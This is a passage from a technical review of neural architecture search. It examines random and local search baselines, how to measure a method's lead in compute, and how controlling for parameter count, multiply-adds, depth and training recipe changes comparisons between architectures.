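The search compute figures also leave out the tuning that helped the random method. With DARTS's settings for training the shared weights, its four CIFAR-10 trials averaged 3.45%. Li and Talwalkar tried five settings before they reached an average of 3.03%, with another round of attempts for each setting. They note that nobody knows how much tuning went into the DARTS settings either. They ran ASHA with its default settings and no such tuning, which makes it the cleaner baseline of the two, even though its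 scores are worse.

### Where random search falls behind

On NASBench-101, by contrast, random search leaves room for improvement. In *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2019) let random search train 2,000 of the benchmark's 423,624 networks and pick the one with the best validation accuracy. The chosen networks averaged 93.66% accuracy on the test images, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Picking the network with the best validation accuracy in the whole benchmark gives 94.18%. The best test accuracy of any network is 94.32%, which even a complete search misses because it has to choose by noisy validation scores.

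After 2,000 random attempts, random search is still half a percentage point below the achievable accuracy. Regularized evolution reached 93.97% with the same number of attempts. It keeps a population of architectures, repeatedly copies a good one with a small random change and drops the oldest. Wen and colleagues' method did better still. It trains 172 random architectures, fits a model that predicts accuracy from an architecture's graph, and then trains only the candidates with the best predictions. It was about 23 times faster than evolution at reaching the test accuracy that evolution achieved after training 5,000 networks. Most of the networks it trained were random draws, but it used their results to choose the remaining candidates, whereas random search only keeps the best result.

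In the formula *F*(*x*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the result of random search depends on the number of draws and the share of architectures that score below *x*, not on the size of the space. If a fraction *p* of the space is good enough, random search needs 1/*p* draws on average to find a good architecture, and about 3/*p* to be 95% sure of finding one. If 3% of the space is good, a hundred draws are enough for that 95%, whether the space holds a thousand architectures or 10¹⁸. Random search has trouble in large spaces built from basic parts with few restrictions, because good networks are rare there. White, Safari and colleagues note in their survey that hand-picked restrictions make a good architecture easier to find but make the search less likely to discover anything new.

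In *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search*, den Ottelander, Dushatskiy and colleagues (2020) compared four search methods in a space they built. Each network has 14 positions, and each position holds one of two convolutional blocks or an "identity" that passes its input on unchanged. The team wanted accurate networks that need little computation, and the networks that need the least consist mostly of identities. With three equally likely options per position, only about one random draw in 250 has ten or more identities, and only one in 4.8 million has 14. Random search was clearly the worst of the four methods because it hardly ever produced a small network.

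Den Ottelander and colleagues found almost no difference between the methods on NASBench-101. They scored each method by how well its networks covered the whole range of trade-offs between accuracy and size, and a difference of a few tenths of a point in accuracy barely changes that score. Wen and colleagues measured something different, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

### Local search as a baseline

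Random search ignores everything it has learned from earlier draws. Local search is nearly as simple and does use it. White, Nolen and Savani (2020), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, describe the basic version:

1. Draw an architecture at random and train it.
2. Train all its neighbours, meaning the architectures that differ from it in one operation or one connection.
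3. Move to the best neighbour and repeat.
4. Stop when no neighbour is better. If there is compute left, start again from a new random architecture.

In NAS-Bench-201, each of a cell's six edges can switch to four other operations, so every architecture has 24 neighbours. The method works only if neighbours tend to have similar accuracy. To see what happens when they don't, White, Nolen and Savani replaced all the accuracies in the table with random numbers. Each architecture then has a 1 in 25 chance of being a dead end (better than all its neighbours but not necessarily the best overall), because it and its 24 neighbours are equally likely to rank first. The expected number of dead ends among the 15,625 architectures is therefore 625, and the experiment produced 616.

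The real table has far fewer dead ends. When each architecture's accuracy was averaged over its three training runs, there were 21, counting the global best, and 47.4% of all possible starting points led to the best architecture. When the search used a single training run instead, dead ends rose to 55 and the share of successful starts fell to 6.71%. Seed noise creates false dead ends, so White, Nolen and Savani recommend less noisy training as well as local search as a baseline.

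Local search beat random search, evolution and two kinds of Bayesian optimization when each had 300 evaluations and the noise was reduced. This held on both NASBench-101 and NAS-Bench-301, a model that predicts accuracies in the DARTS space. With the usual noise, local search did about as well as Bayesian optimization. Den Ottelander and colleagues independently recommended local search too, after a version with no settings to tune did almost as well as two evolutionary algorithms in their own search space. Having no settings matters for a control because it leaves little room to weaken the baseline with bad tuning or strengthen it with uncounted tuning attempts.

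### Measuring a lead in compute

A difference in accuracy is hard to interpret when all the good networks in a space are within half a point of each other. Li and Talwalkar suggest instead reporting a "multiple of random search", which is how many times as much compute random search would need to get the same result. Researchers had already used such a measure for tuning other machine-learning settings.

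*ZAPS* (Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun, 2026) gave several methods 200 evaluations each on NAS-Bench-201 and counted how many of the 100 best architectures each method had evaluated. Random search finds a share of the top 100 equal to the share of the space it covers. Local search found 17.3% of the top 100 on CIFAR-10. To match that, random search would have to evaluate 17.3% of the 15,625 architectures, or about 2,700, which is 13.5 times the budget. Regularized evolution found 27.0%, which random search would need about 21 times the budget to match.

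These large multiples correspond to small differences in accuracy. Random search's best architecture was 0.66% below the best in the space, and evolution's was 0.11% below, a difference of about half a percentage point. The multiple also depends on the search space. On a subset of 9,781 NASBench-101 architectures, evolution's lead over random search corresponds to a multiple of only 3.5. The subset partly explains the lower multiple, since about a third of evolution's changes led to architectures it had already evaluated, which Touayouch and colleagues replaced with random draws.

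*QuaNAS* (Satria, Sunaryono and colleagues, 2026) ran the same three baselines with 100 evaluations on 12 new datasets of images, text, tables and time series. It measured regret, which is 0 when a method has found the best candidate and 1 when the best it has found is as good as the median. Regret is averaged over the whole search, so finding good candidates earlier gives a lower score.

| Test | Random search | Local search | Regularized evolution |
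|---|---|---|---|
| Touayouch and colleagues, NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-10: gap to the best after 200 evaluations (%) | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Satria and colleagues, NAS-Bench-201, three datasets: average regret over 100 evaluations | 0.287 | 0.169 | 0.210 |
| Satria and colleagues, 12 new datasets: average regret over 100 evaluations | 0.224 | 0.177 | 0.184 |

Local search beat random search on all 12 datasets, but the size of its lead in accuracy depends on how widely scores vary within each search space. Its average lead was 1.4 points on a chess endgame dataset, where the best candidate is 14.4 points above the median, and 0.01 points on a credit default dataset, where the best candidate is 0.62 points above the median. Evolution overtakes local search only in the longer runs of Touayouch and colleagues, perhaps because evolution's first few dozen architectures are random.

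Search methods that make the same number of evaluations do not always use the same amount of compute. In Satria and colleagues' experiments, 100 evaluations took an average of 602 seconds with random search, 660 with local search, and 914 with their own method, QuaNAS. QuaNAS was slower partly because it concentrates on promising architectures, which tend to be larger and take longer to train. Random search could have made about 50 more draws in 914 seconds. These would not have closed the gap, because QuaNAS came close to the best candidate in 197 seconds on average, and random search got that close in only a third of its runs.

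Information from earlier searches is harder to account for. QuaNAS begins with the results of searches on 6 to 15 earlier datasets, and its average regret on the 12 new ones was 0.058. The same kind of search without those earlier results had a regret of 0.130, still well below the 0.224 of random search. The difference between 0.058 and 0.130 comes from the earlier searches, which someone else had already run. A user who has such results can use them without repeating those searches. But only the comparison between 0.130 and 0.224 tests the search strategy with the same number of attempts on both sides.

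## Matching parameter count and computation

Random search can return a network of a different size from another search method's, even with the same compute. In Li and Talwalkar's CIFAR-10 comparison, ASHA's network had 2.2 million parameters, the DARTS network had 3.3 million, and the network from random search with shared weights had 4.3 million. All three had 20 cells and 36 initial channels, so the differences came from the cells. A cell with many skip connections, pooling operations or "none" operations has few weights. Unlike DARTS, Li and Talwalkar allowed "none" in their final networks, and they suspected that excluding it would have improved their results by making the networks more complex.

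DARTS's lead of 0.27 points over ASHA could therefore come from its network having 50% more parameters. DARTS had a smaller lead over random search with shared weights, but its network was the smaller of the two, so matching the sizes would probably shrink the lead over ASHA and increase the lead over random search.

### Tolerances, budgets and fitted lines

The most direct way to match sizes is to keep drawing random architectures and discard any whose parameter count differs from the tested network's by more than, say, 5%. Counting parameters requires no training, so this takes almost no compute even if only one draw in a hundred fits.

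The tolerance should depend on how much size affects error in the search space. In *Zero-Shot Neural Network Evaluation with Sample-Wise Activation Patterns*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2026) ran one search method in the DARTS space with three target sizes. The resulting networks had 3.06, 3.48 and 4.3 million parameters, and their errors on CIFAR-10 were 2.65%, 2.54% and 2.48%. The largest network therefore had 41% more parameters than the smallest and 0.17 points less error. At that rate, a 10% difference in size corresponds to about 0.05 points, which hardly matters for a claimed gain of 0.5 points but does for a gain of 0.1. A 50% difference would correspond to about 0.2 points, most of DARTS's lead over ASHA. This is a rough estimate, because the three networks also had different cells and the training runs of a single network varied by 0.04 to 0.09 points.

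Some controls set only an upper limit. *CAGE-NAS* (2026) describes a method that grows a small network during training. To check whether ordinary training could do as well, the experimenters trained every network with three hidden layers, at least 400 parameters and fewer than a budget of about 600 to 626. With four inputs, one output and hidden layers of widths *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃, the parameter count is

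$$p = 5h_1 + h_1h_2 + h_2 + h_2h_3 + 2h_3 + 1.$$

Widths of 10, 20 and 15, for example, give 601 parameters. An upper limit is suitable here because the grown network has to beat the best alternative, and including smaller networks can't make that easier. If it only had to beat the average, the smaller networks would make the test easier.

Both methods ignore random networks outside the permitted range, even if someone has already trained them. Regression uses them all. Researchers fit a line such as

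$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log(\text{parameters})$$

to the random networks and check how far the tested network lies above it. The danger is that the line gives a prediction for any size. If the tested network is larger than all the random ones, the adjustment depends on an extrapolation that no data support. With a tolerance, there would simply be no networks left to compare, and the problem would be obvious.

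### Rescaling the width

Researchers can also change the size of the control itself. A convolution with a *k*×*k* filter, *C* input channels and *C* output channels has *k*²*C*² weights, so the parameter count grows roughly with the square of the width. To make ASHA's network 1.5 times as large, they would multiply its 36 channels by √1.5 ≈ 1.22, which gives 44. The rule predicts

$$2.2 \times (44/36)^2 \approx 3.29 \text{ million parameters},$$

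close to the 3.3 million of the DARTS network. The 4.3-million network would have to shrink to 31 or 32 channels.

The rule is only approximate, because some weights grow with the width rather than its square. The separable convolutions in the DARTS space first apply one small filter to each channel and then mix the channels with a 1×1 convolution. With 3×3 filters, the first step has 9*C* weights and the second has *C*². The network doubles its channels each time it halves the image's height and width, so most of its weights are in the wide later layers, where the *C*² part dominates. Adding up one such convolution at each of the three widths gives a growth factor of 1.47 instead of 1.49, or about 3.24 million parameters. *Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search* reports 39.24 million parameters for a network with 128 channels and 86.94 million for one with the same cell and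 192 channels, a factor of 2.22, compared with the 2.25 the rule predicts.

Besides adding parameters, widening the network from 36 to 44 channels raises the multiply-adds by about half and the memory taken up by the layers' outputs by 22%. It also makes the network wider relative to its depth, and a learning rate or regularisation that suited 36 channels may not suit 44. ASHA picked its cell by training networks with 36 channels, and a different cell might have been selected at 44. Adding cells instead of channels would avoid some of these changes but make the network deeper.

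A more robust comparison is to train both architectures at several widths and plot error against size. If one curve lies below the other at every size, the result doesn't depend on the choice of width.

### Reweighting two sets of networks

Some claims concern a whole search space, so researchers have to compare two sets of random networks. Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition*, show how size can distort such a comparison. They used two versions of ResNeXt, a hand-designed family of image networks. ResNeXt-A and ResNeXt-B have the same type of building block and differ only in the values a random draw can take. The number of channels ranges from 16 to 256 in A and from 64 to 1,024 in B. B also allows more groups. (A grouped convolution mixes channels only within each group, which takes fewer weights.)

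The team trained 25,000 random networks from each version. At every error threshold, a larger share of B's networks had errors below it, so B looked like the better design. But A had many more small networks, and B had a long tail of large ones.

One remedy is to sort the networks into size bins and compare A with B within each bin. Radosavovic and colleagues tried this and then combined the bins into a single curve for each set:

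1. Divide the range of parameter counts into *k* bins.
2. Count the networks in each bin. Call the number in bin *j* *m<sub>j</sub>*.
3. Give each network in bin *j* a weight of 1/(*k m<sub>j</sub>*), so that the weights in every bin add up to 1/*k*.
4. For each error level *e*, add up the weights of the networks whose error is below *e*.

As a formula, the last step is

$$\hat F(e) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \mathbf{1}[e_i < e],$$

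where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of network *i*, *e<sub>i</sub>* is its error, and the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose sets A and B are each divided into a bin of small networks and a bin of large ones, and that in both sets 30% of the small networks and 60% of the large ones have an error below 8%. If A has 80 small and 20 large networks, 36% of A passes. If B has 20 small and 80 large networks, 54% of B passes. B scores higher only because it has more large networks, so when each bin is reweighted to count for half, both sets score 45%.

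With the real networks, reweighting removed most of the gap, whether the team measured size in parameters or in multiply-adds. A small gap remained, perhaps because B's networks are wider and have more groups.

The method needs both sets to have enough networks in every bin. If one of ten bins contains only two networks, each counts for 5% of the curve, and an empty bin can't be weighted. This was a problem for the five spaces the team took from architecture search papers, because with a fixed width and number of cells, networks from different spaces covered different ranges of size. The team therefore also drew the initial width (16, 24 or 32 channels) and the number of cells (from 4 to 20) at random.

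They trained about 1,000 networks from each space. After reweighting, the DARTS space was the best overall, and the two oldest spaces, NASNet and Amoeba, were clearly the worst. Since all the networks were drawn at random, some of the progress reported in search papers may have come from better spaces.

The team also compared the DARTS space with ResNeXt, whose networks vary only in numbers such as depth, width and groups, not in how their operations connect. ResNeXt-B matched DARTS at equal parameter counts and was slightly worse at equal multiply-adds, while ResNeXt-A was worse in both comparisons. So at a given size, the elaborate DARTS cells had little advantage over a well-chosen range of plain repeated blocks.

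A comparison of individual networks supports the same conclusion. With the same training recipe, the published DARTS network (3.4 million parameters) had an error of 2.63%, and a widened version of the best ResNeXt-B network (2.5 million parameters) had an error of 2.75%. At the rough rate from Peng and colleagues' three networks, the difference in size alone could account for the 0.12-point difference in error.

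### Parameter count as a rival predictor

A simple way to check whether a search just selects large networks is to compare its choice with the largest network from the same random draws. Researchers have applied this control mainly to training-free scores, which use a few calculations on a network's untrained weights to predict its accuracy after training.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Training-free NAS Metrics*, tested three scores for picking a network. For each score, they drew 100 random networks, picked the one with the highest score and looked up its accuracy. They repeated this five times. Two of the scores, LR1 and LR2, estimate how many linear pieces a network divides its input space into. The third, NTK, estimates how fast the network will learn.

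| Picked by | NASBench-101, CIFAR-10 (%) | NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-10 (%) | NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-100 (%) | NAS-Bench-201, ImageNet16-120 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 92.6 | 93.2 | 70.1 | 41.6 |
| LR1 | 91.6 | 92.3 | 66.2 | 43.1 |
| NTK | 91.2 | 91.9 | 66.6 | 41.4 |
| LR2 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 69.3 | 43.3 |

Parameter count did best in two of the four columns and LR2 in the other two, though many of the differences were smaller than the spread between repeats. LR2 was also the score most closely correlated with parameter count, with a Kendall's tau of 0.62 on NASBench-101 and 0.56 on NAS-Bench-201.

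To find out what the scores contribute beyond size, the team took eight groups of NAS-Bench-201 networks. All the networks in a group had exactly the same number of parameters. This is possible because only two of the five operations, the 3×3 and 1×1 convolutions, have weights, so cells with the same numbers of each are the same size. There are

$$\frac{6!}{2!\,2!\,2!} \times 3^2 = 810$$

ways to place two of each on a cell's six edges and fill the other two edges with operations that have no weights, and one of the groups has exactly 810 networks. The control is therefore very strict. Within a group, only the positions of the convolutions and the choice of weightless operations vary.

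In these groups, LR2 did worse than every other score and worse than picking a network at random. Structure still mattered. A score that Yang, Yang and colleagues computed after 50 training steps on 100 images beat the training-free scores in every group, usually by more than a percentage point.

Regression gives LR2 a milder verdict. For rankings, the equivalent of the fitted line is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely a score *x* agrees with accuracy *y* once the effect of size *z* has been removed:

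$$\tau_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{\tau_{xy} - \tau_{xz}\tau_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-\tau_{xz}^2)(1-\tau_{yz}^2)}}$$

*CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) measured tau on CIFAR-10 across all of NAS-Bench-201. Tau with accuracy was 0.556 for LR2 (which the paper calls NASWOT) and 0.578 for parameter count. Given the tau of 0.56 between LR2 and parameter count, the partial tau between LR2 and accuracy is about 0.34, so LR2 seems to contain some information beyond size. Perhaps LR2 ranks the weak networks correctly and fails mainly at the top, where the search chooses. Or the adjustment may not have removed the whole effect of size, which can't happen when all the networks are equally large.

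A partial correlation can also differ a lot between datasets. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) correlates a measure of internal representations with accuracy across 255 image models, controlling for parameter count. The correlation is −0.67 on ImageNet and −0.02 on Places-365, a collection of scenes.

Size is even harder to beat as a predictor of performance among transformers, the networks behind modern language models. Serianni and Kalita (2023), in *Training-free Neural Architecture Search for RNNs and Transformers*, trained 500 random networks similar to BERT, a transformer that encodes text, and tested them on a set of language-understanding tasks. Tau between parameter count and the test score was 0.44. Attention Confidence, a training-free score, reached 0.49, but its total automatically rises with the number of features in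 the network. When Serianni and Kalita divided the score by that number, tau fell to 0.30.

Among 8,795 recurrent networks, however, they found no correlation between parameter count and performance. They attribute the difference to the design of the search spaces. Cells in the recurrent space can connect in many ways, whereas the transformer space stacks similar modules in a line, so little besides size can vary. A size-matched control therefore matters much more in some spaces than in others.

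### Newer scores

Parameter count was still competitive with training-free scores in 2025. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025) concludes that none of the earlier training-free scores consistently beats parameter count and multiply-adds. *ZeroLM* (2025) finds that most scores do worse than parameter count in tests on BERT-style networks, with Attention Confidence as an exception.

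Some scores in 2026 papers do better. On 500 BERT-style networks, Peng and colleagues report a Spearman correlation with test performance of 0.711 for their score and 0.653 for parameter count. (Like tau, Spearman's correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, but its values are usually higher.) For image networks, they also tried multiplying the score by a bell-shaped function of parameter count, which favours networks near a chosen size. They added this function to control the size of the networks a search returns, but it also made the score a better predictor in cell-based spaces. Some of the improved score's accuracy there must therefore come from parameter count.

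Yang, Wang and colleagues compared 19 existing scores, including parameter count and multiply-adds, under one protocol. The table gives Spearman correlations with accuracy for a few of them. The first two search spaces vary the structure of a cell, while the last, the size space of NATS-Bench, varies only layer widths.

| Score | NAS-Bench-201 | NASBench-101 | NATS-Bench size space |
|---|---|---|---|
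| Parameter count | 0.724 | 0.397 | 0.824 |
| Multiply-adds | 0.724 | 0.397 | 0.512 |
| NASWOT (LR2) | 0.759 | 0.309 | 0.488 |
| ZiCo | 0.790 | 0.621 | 0.841 |
| AZ-NAS | 0.897 | 0.676 | 0.756 |

Yang, Wang and colleagues write that no single score robustly beats parameter count across both kinds of space. Their results don't quite support this, because ZiCo beats parameter count in all three columns and in a fourth space they tested, though by only 0.017 in the size space. AZ-NAS, which combines several scores, beats parameter count by a wide margin when structure varies but falls behind it when only width varies.

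None of these correlations controls for size. *Neural Spectral Capacity* (Zhu, Zhao and Lu, 2026) controls for it in BERT-style networks by comparing only pairs whose parameter counts differ by less than 10%. Within these pairs, tau for parameter count fell to 0.082, as expected if the matching works. Tau for the paper's new score was still 0.505, which means that the score ordered about three quarters of the pairs correctly.

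The new score can differ between networks of equal size because it depends on the shapes of their weight matrices. It sums a quantity computed from each matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. A 64×64 matrix and a 16×256 matrix both have 4,096 weights, but the first has 64 singular values and the second has 16. The result is good evidence that something other than parameter count predicts performance in this space, though networks with equal parameter counts may differ in depth.

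Final comparisons of selected networks often don't control for size. Yang, Wang and colleagues used several methods to pick a network from the same 100,000 candidates in the DARTS space and trained each pick with five seeds. The network picked by their own method had 4.56 million parameters and an error of 2.81%, while the random one had 3.23 million parameters and an error of 3.09%. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the AZ-NAS pick had 4.26 million parameters and an error of 3.11%. Training a random network with about 4.56 million parameters would show how much of the 0.28-point gain remains at equal size. If the networks started with the usual 36 channels, widening the random one to 43 would bring it to about that size.

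### Equal parameters or equal multiply-adds

Three 3×3 convolutions from different stages of a network that doubles its channels whenever it halves the image's height and width show how far parameters and multiply-adds can diverge:

| Image size | Channels | Weights | Multiply-adds (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 36 | 11,664 | 11.9 |
| 16×16 | 72 | 46,656 | 11.9 |
| 8×8 | 144 | 186,624 | 11.9 |

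All three need the same computation, but the last has 16 times as many weights as the first. A network can therefore gain many parameters without extra multiply-adds by moving computation from early layers to late ones. If researchers match only multiply-adds, the control may have far fewer parameters than the tested network. If they match only parameters, the tested network may perform better because it does more arithmetic.

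Matching parameter count also nearly matches multiply-adds in some search spaces, but not in all. Touayouch and colleagues found a correlation of 0.996 between the two on NAS-Bench-201. Every network there repeats one cell at each image size, so adding a convolution to the cell raises both counts in a fixed proportion. In the NATS-Bench size space, each layer can have its own width, so the two counts diverge. That is why parameter count predicts accuracy there much better than multiply-adds do (0.824 against 0.512).

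The right control depends on the claim. If a paper claims that a network makes better use of its weights, the control should have the same parameter count. If it claims better accuracy for the same amount of arithmetic, such as on a phone, the control should have the same number of multiply-adds. Researchers can also keep only the random networks that match the searched network on both measures within a tolerance, which they can check without training.

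### When choosing the size is part of the gain

One objection to matching on size is that it hides a real benefit of the search. Suppose a search can choose networks of any size up to a limit, and it returns a large one because large networks are more accurate. That network is better than one drawn at random from the same range of sizes. A comparison with size-matched random networks doesn't measure this advantage, because those networks are just as large.

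The objection is correct for a claim that the search method is useful, but it doesn't support a claim about wiring. Suppose random networks average 96.5%, random networks of the searched network's size average 96.9%, and the searched network reaches 97.0%. The method gains 0.5 points over random sampling, of which 0.4 come from choosing a larger network and at most 0.1 from how its operations connect. Both figures are worth reporting, but a paper that credits all 0.5 points to a newly discovered structure is wrong.

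Even the claim about the method needs a suitable baseline, because picking the largest network allowed doesn't require a search. In the ResNet and ResNeXt spaces that Radosavovic and colleagues studied, the best networks were the largest ones, all the way up to the limit. Choosing a large size is therefore less impressive there than in a space like Serianni and Kalita's recurrent networks, where larger networks were no better on average. A fair test gives random search the same upper limit and the same freedom to choose any size below it, much as the *CAGE-NAS* experiment did for its exhaustive search.

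Changing a network's wiring sometimes changes its size too. Replacing a skip connection with a convolution, for example, adds weights. To keep the total fixed, researchers have to remove weights elsewhere, perhaps by narrowing every layer or using fewer cells. The comparison then tests whether the weights are more useful in the new convolution than where they were before, and the result may depend on where they were removed. Running the control with each method of removal would show whether it does.

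## Matching depth and training recipe

Two networks with the same number of weights can differ greatly in depth. For example, a cell might have four nodes, each of which applies a 3×3 convolution with 36 channels to the sum of its inputs. Each convolution has 11,664 weights however the nodes connect, so 20 copies of the cell have 933,120. The longest path through the network crosses 80 convolutions if the four nodes form a chain, each reading the one before it, but 20 if every node reads only the cell's inputs. Both versions need the same number of multiply-adds.

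A control that fixes only parameter count lets depth vary. In *Analyzing Neural Networks Based on Random Graphs* (2020), each of the 1,020 randomly wired networks has about 853,000 parameters, but the length of the longest path varies with the wiring. If a tested network outperforms such a set, its depth may be the reason.

### Drawing random networks of a given depth

As with size, the simplest way to match depth is to draw random wirings and discard those with the wrong depth. A cell's inputs have level 0, and each node's level, computed in order, is one more than the highest level among the inputs and nodes that feed into it. The highest level in the cell is the length of its longest path, which is its depth.

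How many draws pass depends on the tested cell. In the DARTS space, a cell has two inputs and four nodes, and each node reads from two earlier points. If those two have to be different, there are 1 × 3 × 6 × 10 = 180 wirings:

| Operations on the cell's longest path | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of wirings | 1 | 63 | 92 | 24 |

The published DARTS cell has a depth of 2, and about a third of randomly drawn cells match it. Without filtering by depth, 64% of the random cells would be deeper than the DARTS cell.

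In large graphs the filter may reject nearly every draw. Researchers can then build the networks to the right depth *d* directly:

1. Connect *d* nodes in a chain and give them levels 1 to *d*.
2. Give every other node a random level from 1 to *d*.
3. Draw the remaining connections at random, but only from lower levels to higher ones.

Every step along a path now goes up at least one level, so no path can be longer than the chain. Unlike the filter, this procedure doesn't make all wirings of the right depth equally likely.

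Depth, width and parameter count can't all stay fixed while the connections vary freely. A plain chain of *D* convolutions with 3×3 filters and *C* channels has 9*DC*² weights, so any two of the three quantities determine the third. If the chain is shortened from 80 convolutions to 20, it has to be widened from 36 channels to 72 to keep the same number of weights.

Cells with branches have more freedom, but every node on the longest path must take input from the node before it, which limits how many nodes can be in parallel. Shu, Wang and Cai (2019), in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, define a cell's width as the sum of its nodes' channels, counting each node in proportion to how much of its input comes directly from the cell's inputs. If each node has *c* channels, the width can reach 4*c* at depth 1 but only 2.5*c* at depth 4. The DARTS cell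 has a width of 3.5*c*, and 12 of the 180 wirings, including its own, have the same depth and width. Only one wiring has depth 1, so a depth-1 cell has no depth-matched random control unless researchers randomise its operations instead.

Matching depth is easier in spaces where networks vary in their widths rather than their wiring. *Designing Network Design Spaces* (Radosavovic, Kosaraju et al., 2020) compared random networks of exactly 20 blocks with random networks of any depth. The fixed-depth networks did as well as the others at every level of computation, both on average and at their best.

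### Searched cells are often wide and shallow

Depth is a serious concern for controls in cell-based spaces because search methods seem to be biased toward shallow cells. Shu and colleagues examined the cells published with five search methods and found them close to the widest and shallowest possible. In the ENAS cell, all five nodes read only the cell's inputs. Only one of 2,700 possible wirings has this property if each node reads two different points, and none of the 13 random variants the team drew was as shallow. The cell from AmoebaNet, an evolutionary search, fits the pattern less well because five of its 13 random variants were shallower, although it was wider than all of them.

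To make these variants, the team kept each cell's operations and node order but redrew each operation's inputs. This control nearly matches size but lets depth vary. Trained with the same recipe, the original DARTS cell learned faster and more steadily than its variants, and the deeper and narrower a variant was, the more slowly it learned. Randomising the operations while keeping the connections barely changed learning speed, even though the parameter counts then varied by about 30%.

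Their mathematical explanation uses a simplified cell with only linear operations. It concerns how abruptly the gradient (the direction and size of the next training adjustment) can change when the weights change. If *L<sub>i</sub>* limits this for node *i* when all nodes sit side by side, the limit in a chain is

$$L_i \times \lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_{i-1},$$

where *λ<sub>j</sub>* is the most that node *j*'s weights can stretch a signal. If every *λ* is 1.5, the limit for the fourth node is 3.4 times as high in the chain. Training then needs smaller steps to stay stable. In the experiments, one of the deeper DARTS variants failed to learn at all when the team raised the learning rate tenfold, while at a tenth of the usual rate the cells differed little.

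A search that scores candidates after little training favors those that learn quickly, which may not be the most accurate after full training. When fully trained, most of the searched cells were less accurate than at least one of their 13 random variants. This alone is weak evidence against them, since a cell exactly as good as its variants would lose to at least one of them 13 times out of 14, but it does suggest that the searched cells had no large advantage. The best DARTS variant had the same depth as the original, so depth doesn't explain the difference between those two.

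Shu and colleagues also rewired all five searched cells to be as wide and shallow as possible, changing their parameter counts by less than 2%. Four of the five rewired cells did worse on CIFAR-10. All five did better on CIFAR-100, by 0.39 points on average, and all five did worse on Tiny-ImageNet, by 0.55 points. Shallow cells reliably learned faster, but whether they ended up more accurate depended on the dataset.

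### Searching at one depth and training at another

DARTS searches with 8 cells and builds its final CIFAR network with 20, which makes sense only if the best cells at one depth are also the best at the other. Yang and colleagues trained each of 32 random architectures at two depths. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.54, and architectures moved by up to 18 places.

The paper concludes that the change in depth is a real problem, but tau was even lower in its seed experiment, at 0.48, so noise between runs could explain all of the changes in ranking. Isolating the effect of depth would require training each architecture several times at each depth and comparing the averages.

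On the three smaller datasets in their main benchmark, DARTS used 8 cells for both search and final training. Its average gain over random sampling was smaller there than on the two CIFAR datasets, where the depth changed between search and final training. The datasets differ in other ways too, but here too the depth change was probably not the main limit on DARTS's performance.

### How much the recipe matters

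Yang and colleagues also trained eight random architectures from the DARTS space with each of ten recipes. The simplest recipe ran for 600 epochs with no added techniques. The most elaborate ran for 1,500 epochs and added several, such as blanking out patches of the training images and randomly switching off paths in the network. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed by over 3 points between these two recipes, while the largest gain of any search method over random sampling was 0.69 points. With the best recipe, one of the eight random networks reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the best published result at the time.

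Not all of the 3 points came from training, because the elaborate recipe also enlarged the network. It increased the channels from 36 to 50, which nearly doubles the parameter count.

Changing the training recipe can reverse a comparison. EfficientNet-B5, an image network designed partly by automatic search, has a published error of 16.7% on ImageNet. Radosavovic and colleagues retrained it for 100 epochs with almost no regularisation and got 21.5%, even after retuning the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Their own RegNet, which needs slightly fewer multiply-adds, had an error of 20.1% with the same recipe. EfficientNet's published error is therefore 3.4 points lower than RegNet's, but its error is 1.4 points higher when both networks use the short recipe.

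The short recipe isn't neutral, though. The team had designed the RegNet family using short training without extras, and losing those extras seems to hurt large EfficientNets most. The smallest, B0, lost only 1.2 points. Training RegNet with EfficientNet's recipe as well would show whether RegNet's lead depends on the recipe.

### Why a shared recipe can favour one side

The best learning rate depends on the wiring. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Architecture-aware Scaling of Hyperparameters*, derive a rule for it by looking for the largest rate at which the first training step doesn't change the signals in any layer too much:

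$$\eta \propto \left(\sum_{p} L_p^3\right)^{-1/2}$$

The sum runs over all paths *p* from input to output, and *L<sub>p</sub>* is the number of layers on the path. Suppose a single cell has four nodes and its output adds up all four. If the nodes are side by side, there are four paths of length 1, and the sum is 4. If they form a chain, the paths have lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the sum is 1 + 8 + 27 + 64 = 100. The chain's learning rate should therefore be √(4/100) = 0.2 times the shallow cell's. If researchers tune the rate on the shallow cell and use it for both, the chain may do badly because of the rate.

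In tests on small networks, the rule's predictions correlated at about 0.85 with the best learning rates from a grid search. The rule covers only the start of training and doesn't account for normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside most modern networks.

Chen and colleagues retrained random NAS-Bench-201 architectures, giving each its own learning rate and initial weights. Average accuracy rose by 0.44 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.24 on CIFAR-100. The gaps between architectures shrank, and the ranking changed most among the best ones. Some of the gain may come from longer training, since the team trained the networks until they stopped improving. Still, the accuracy differences in NAS-Bench-201 probably partly reflect how well its single training recipe suits each architecture.

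A learning-rate sweep in *Depth Memory* (2026) shows a shared rate changing the winner. The paper compares its own language-model design, LDM, with others, including one called AttnRes (Block). These are the losses with 400 million parameters, where lower is better:

| Learning rate | LDM | AttnRes (Block) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.4913 | 2.5064 |
| 0.002 | 2.4957 | 2.4950 |

LDM leads by 0.015 when all the designs share a learning rate of 0.001, and is very slightly behind when they share a rate of 0.002. When each design uses its own best rate, LDM leads by 0.004. At 1.5 billion parameters, all the designs did best at 0.001, so sharing that rate would not have distorted the comparison.

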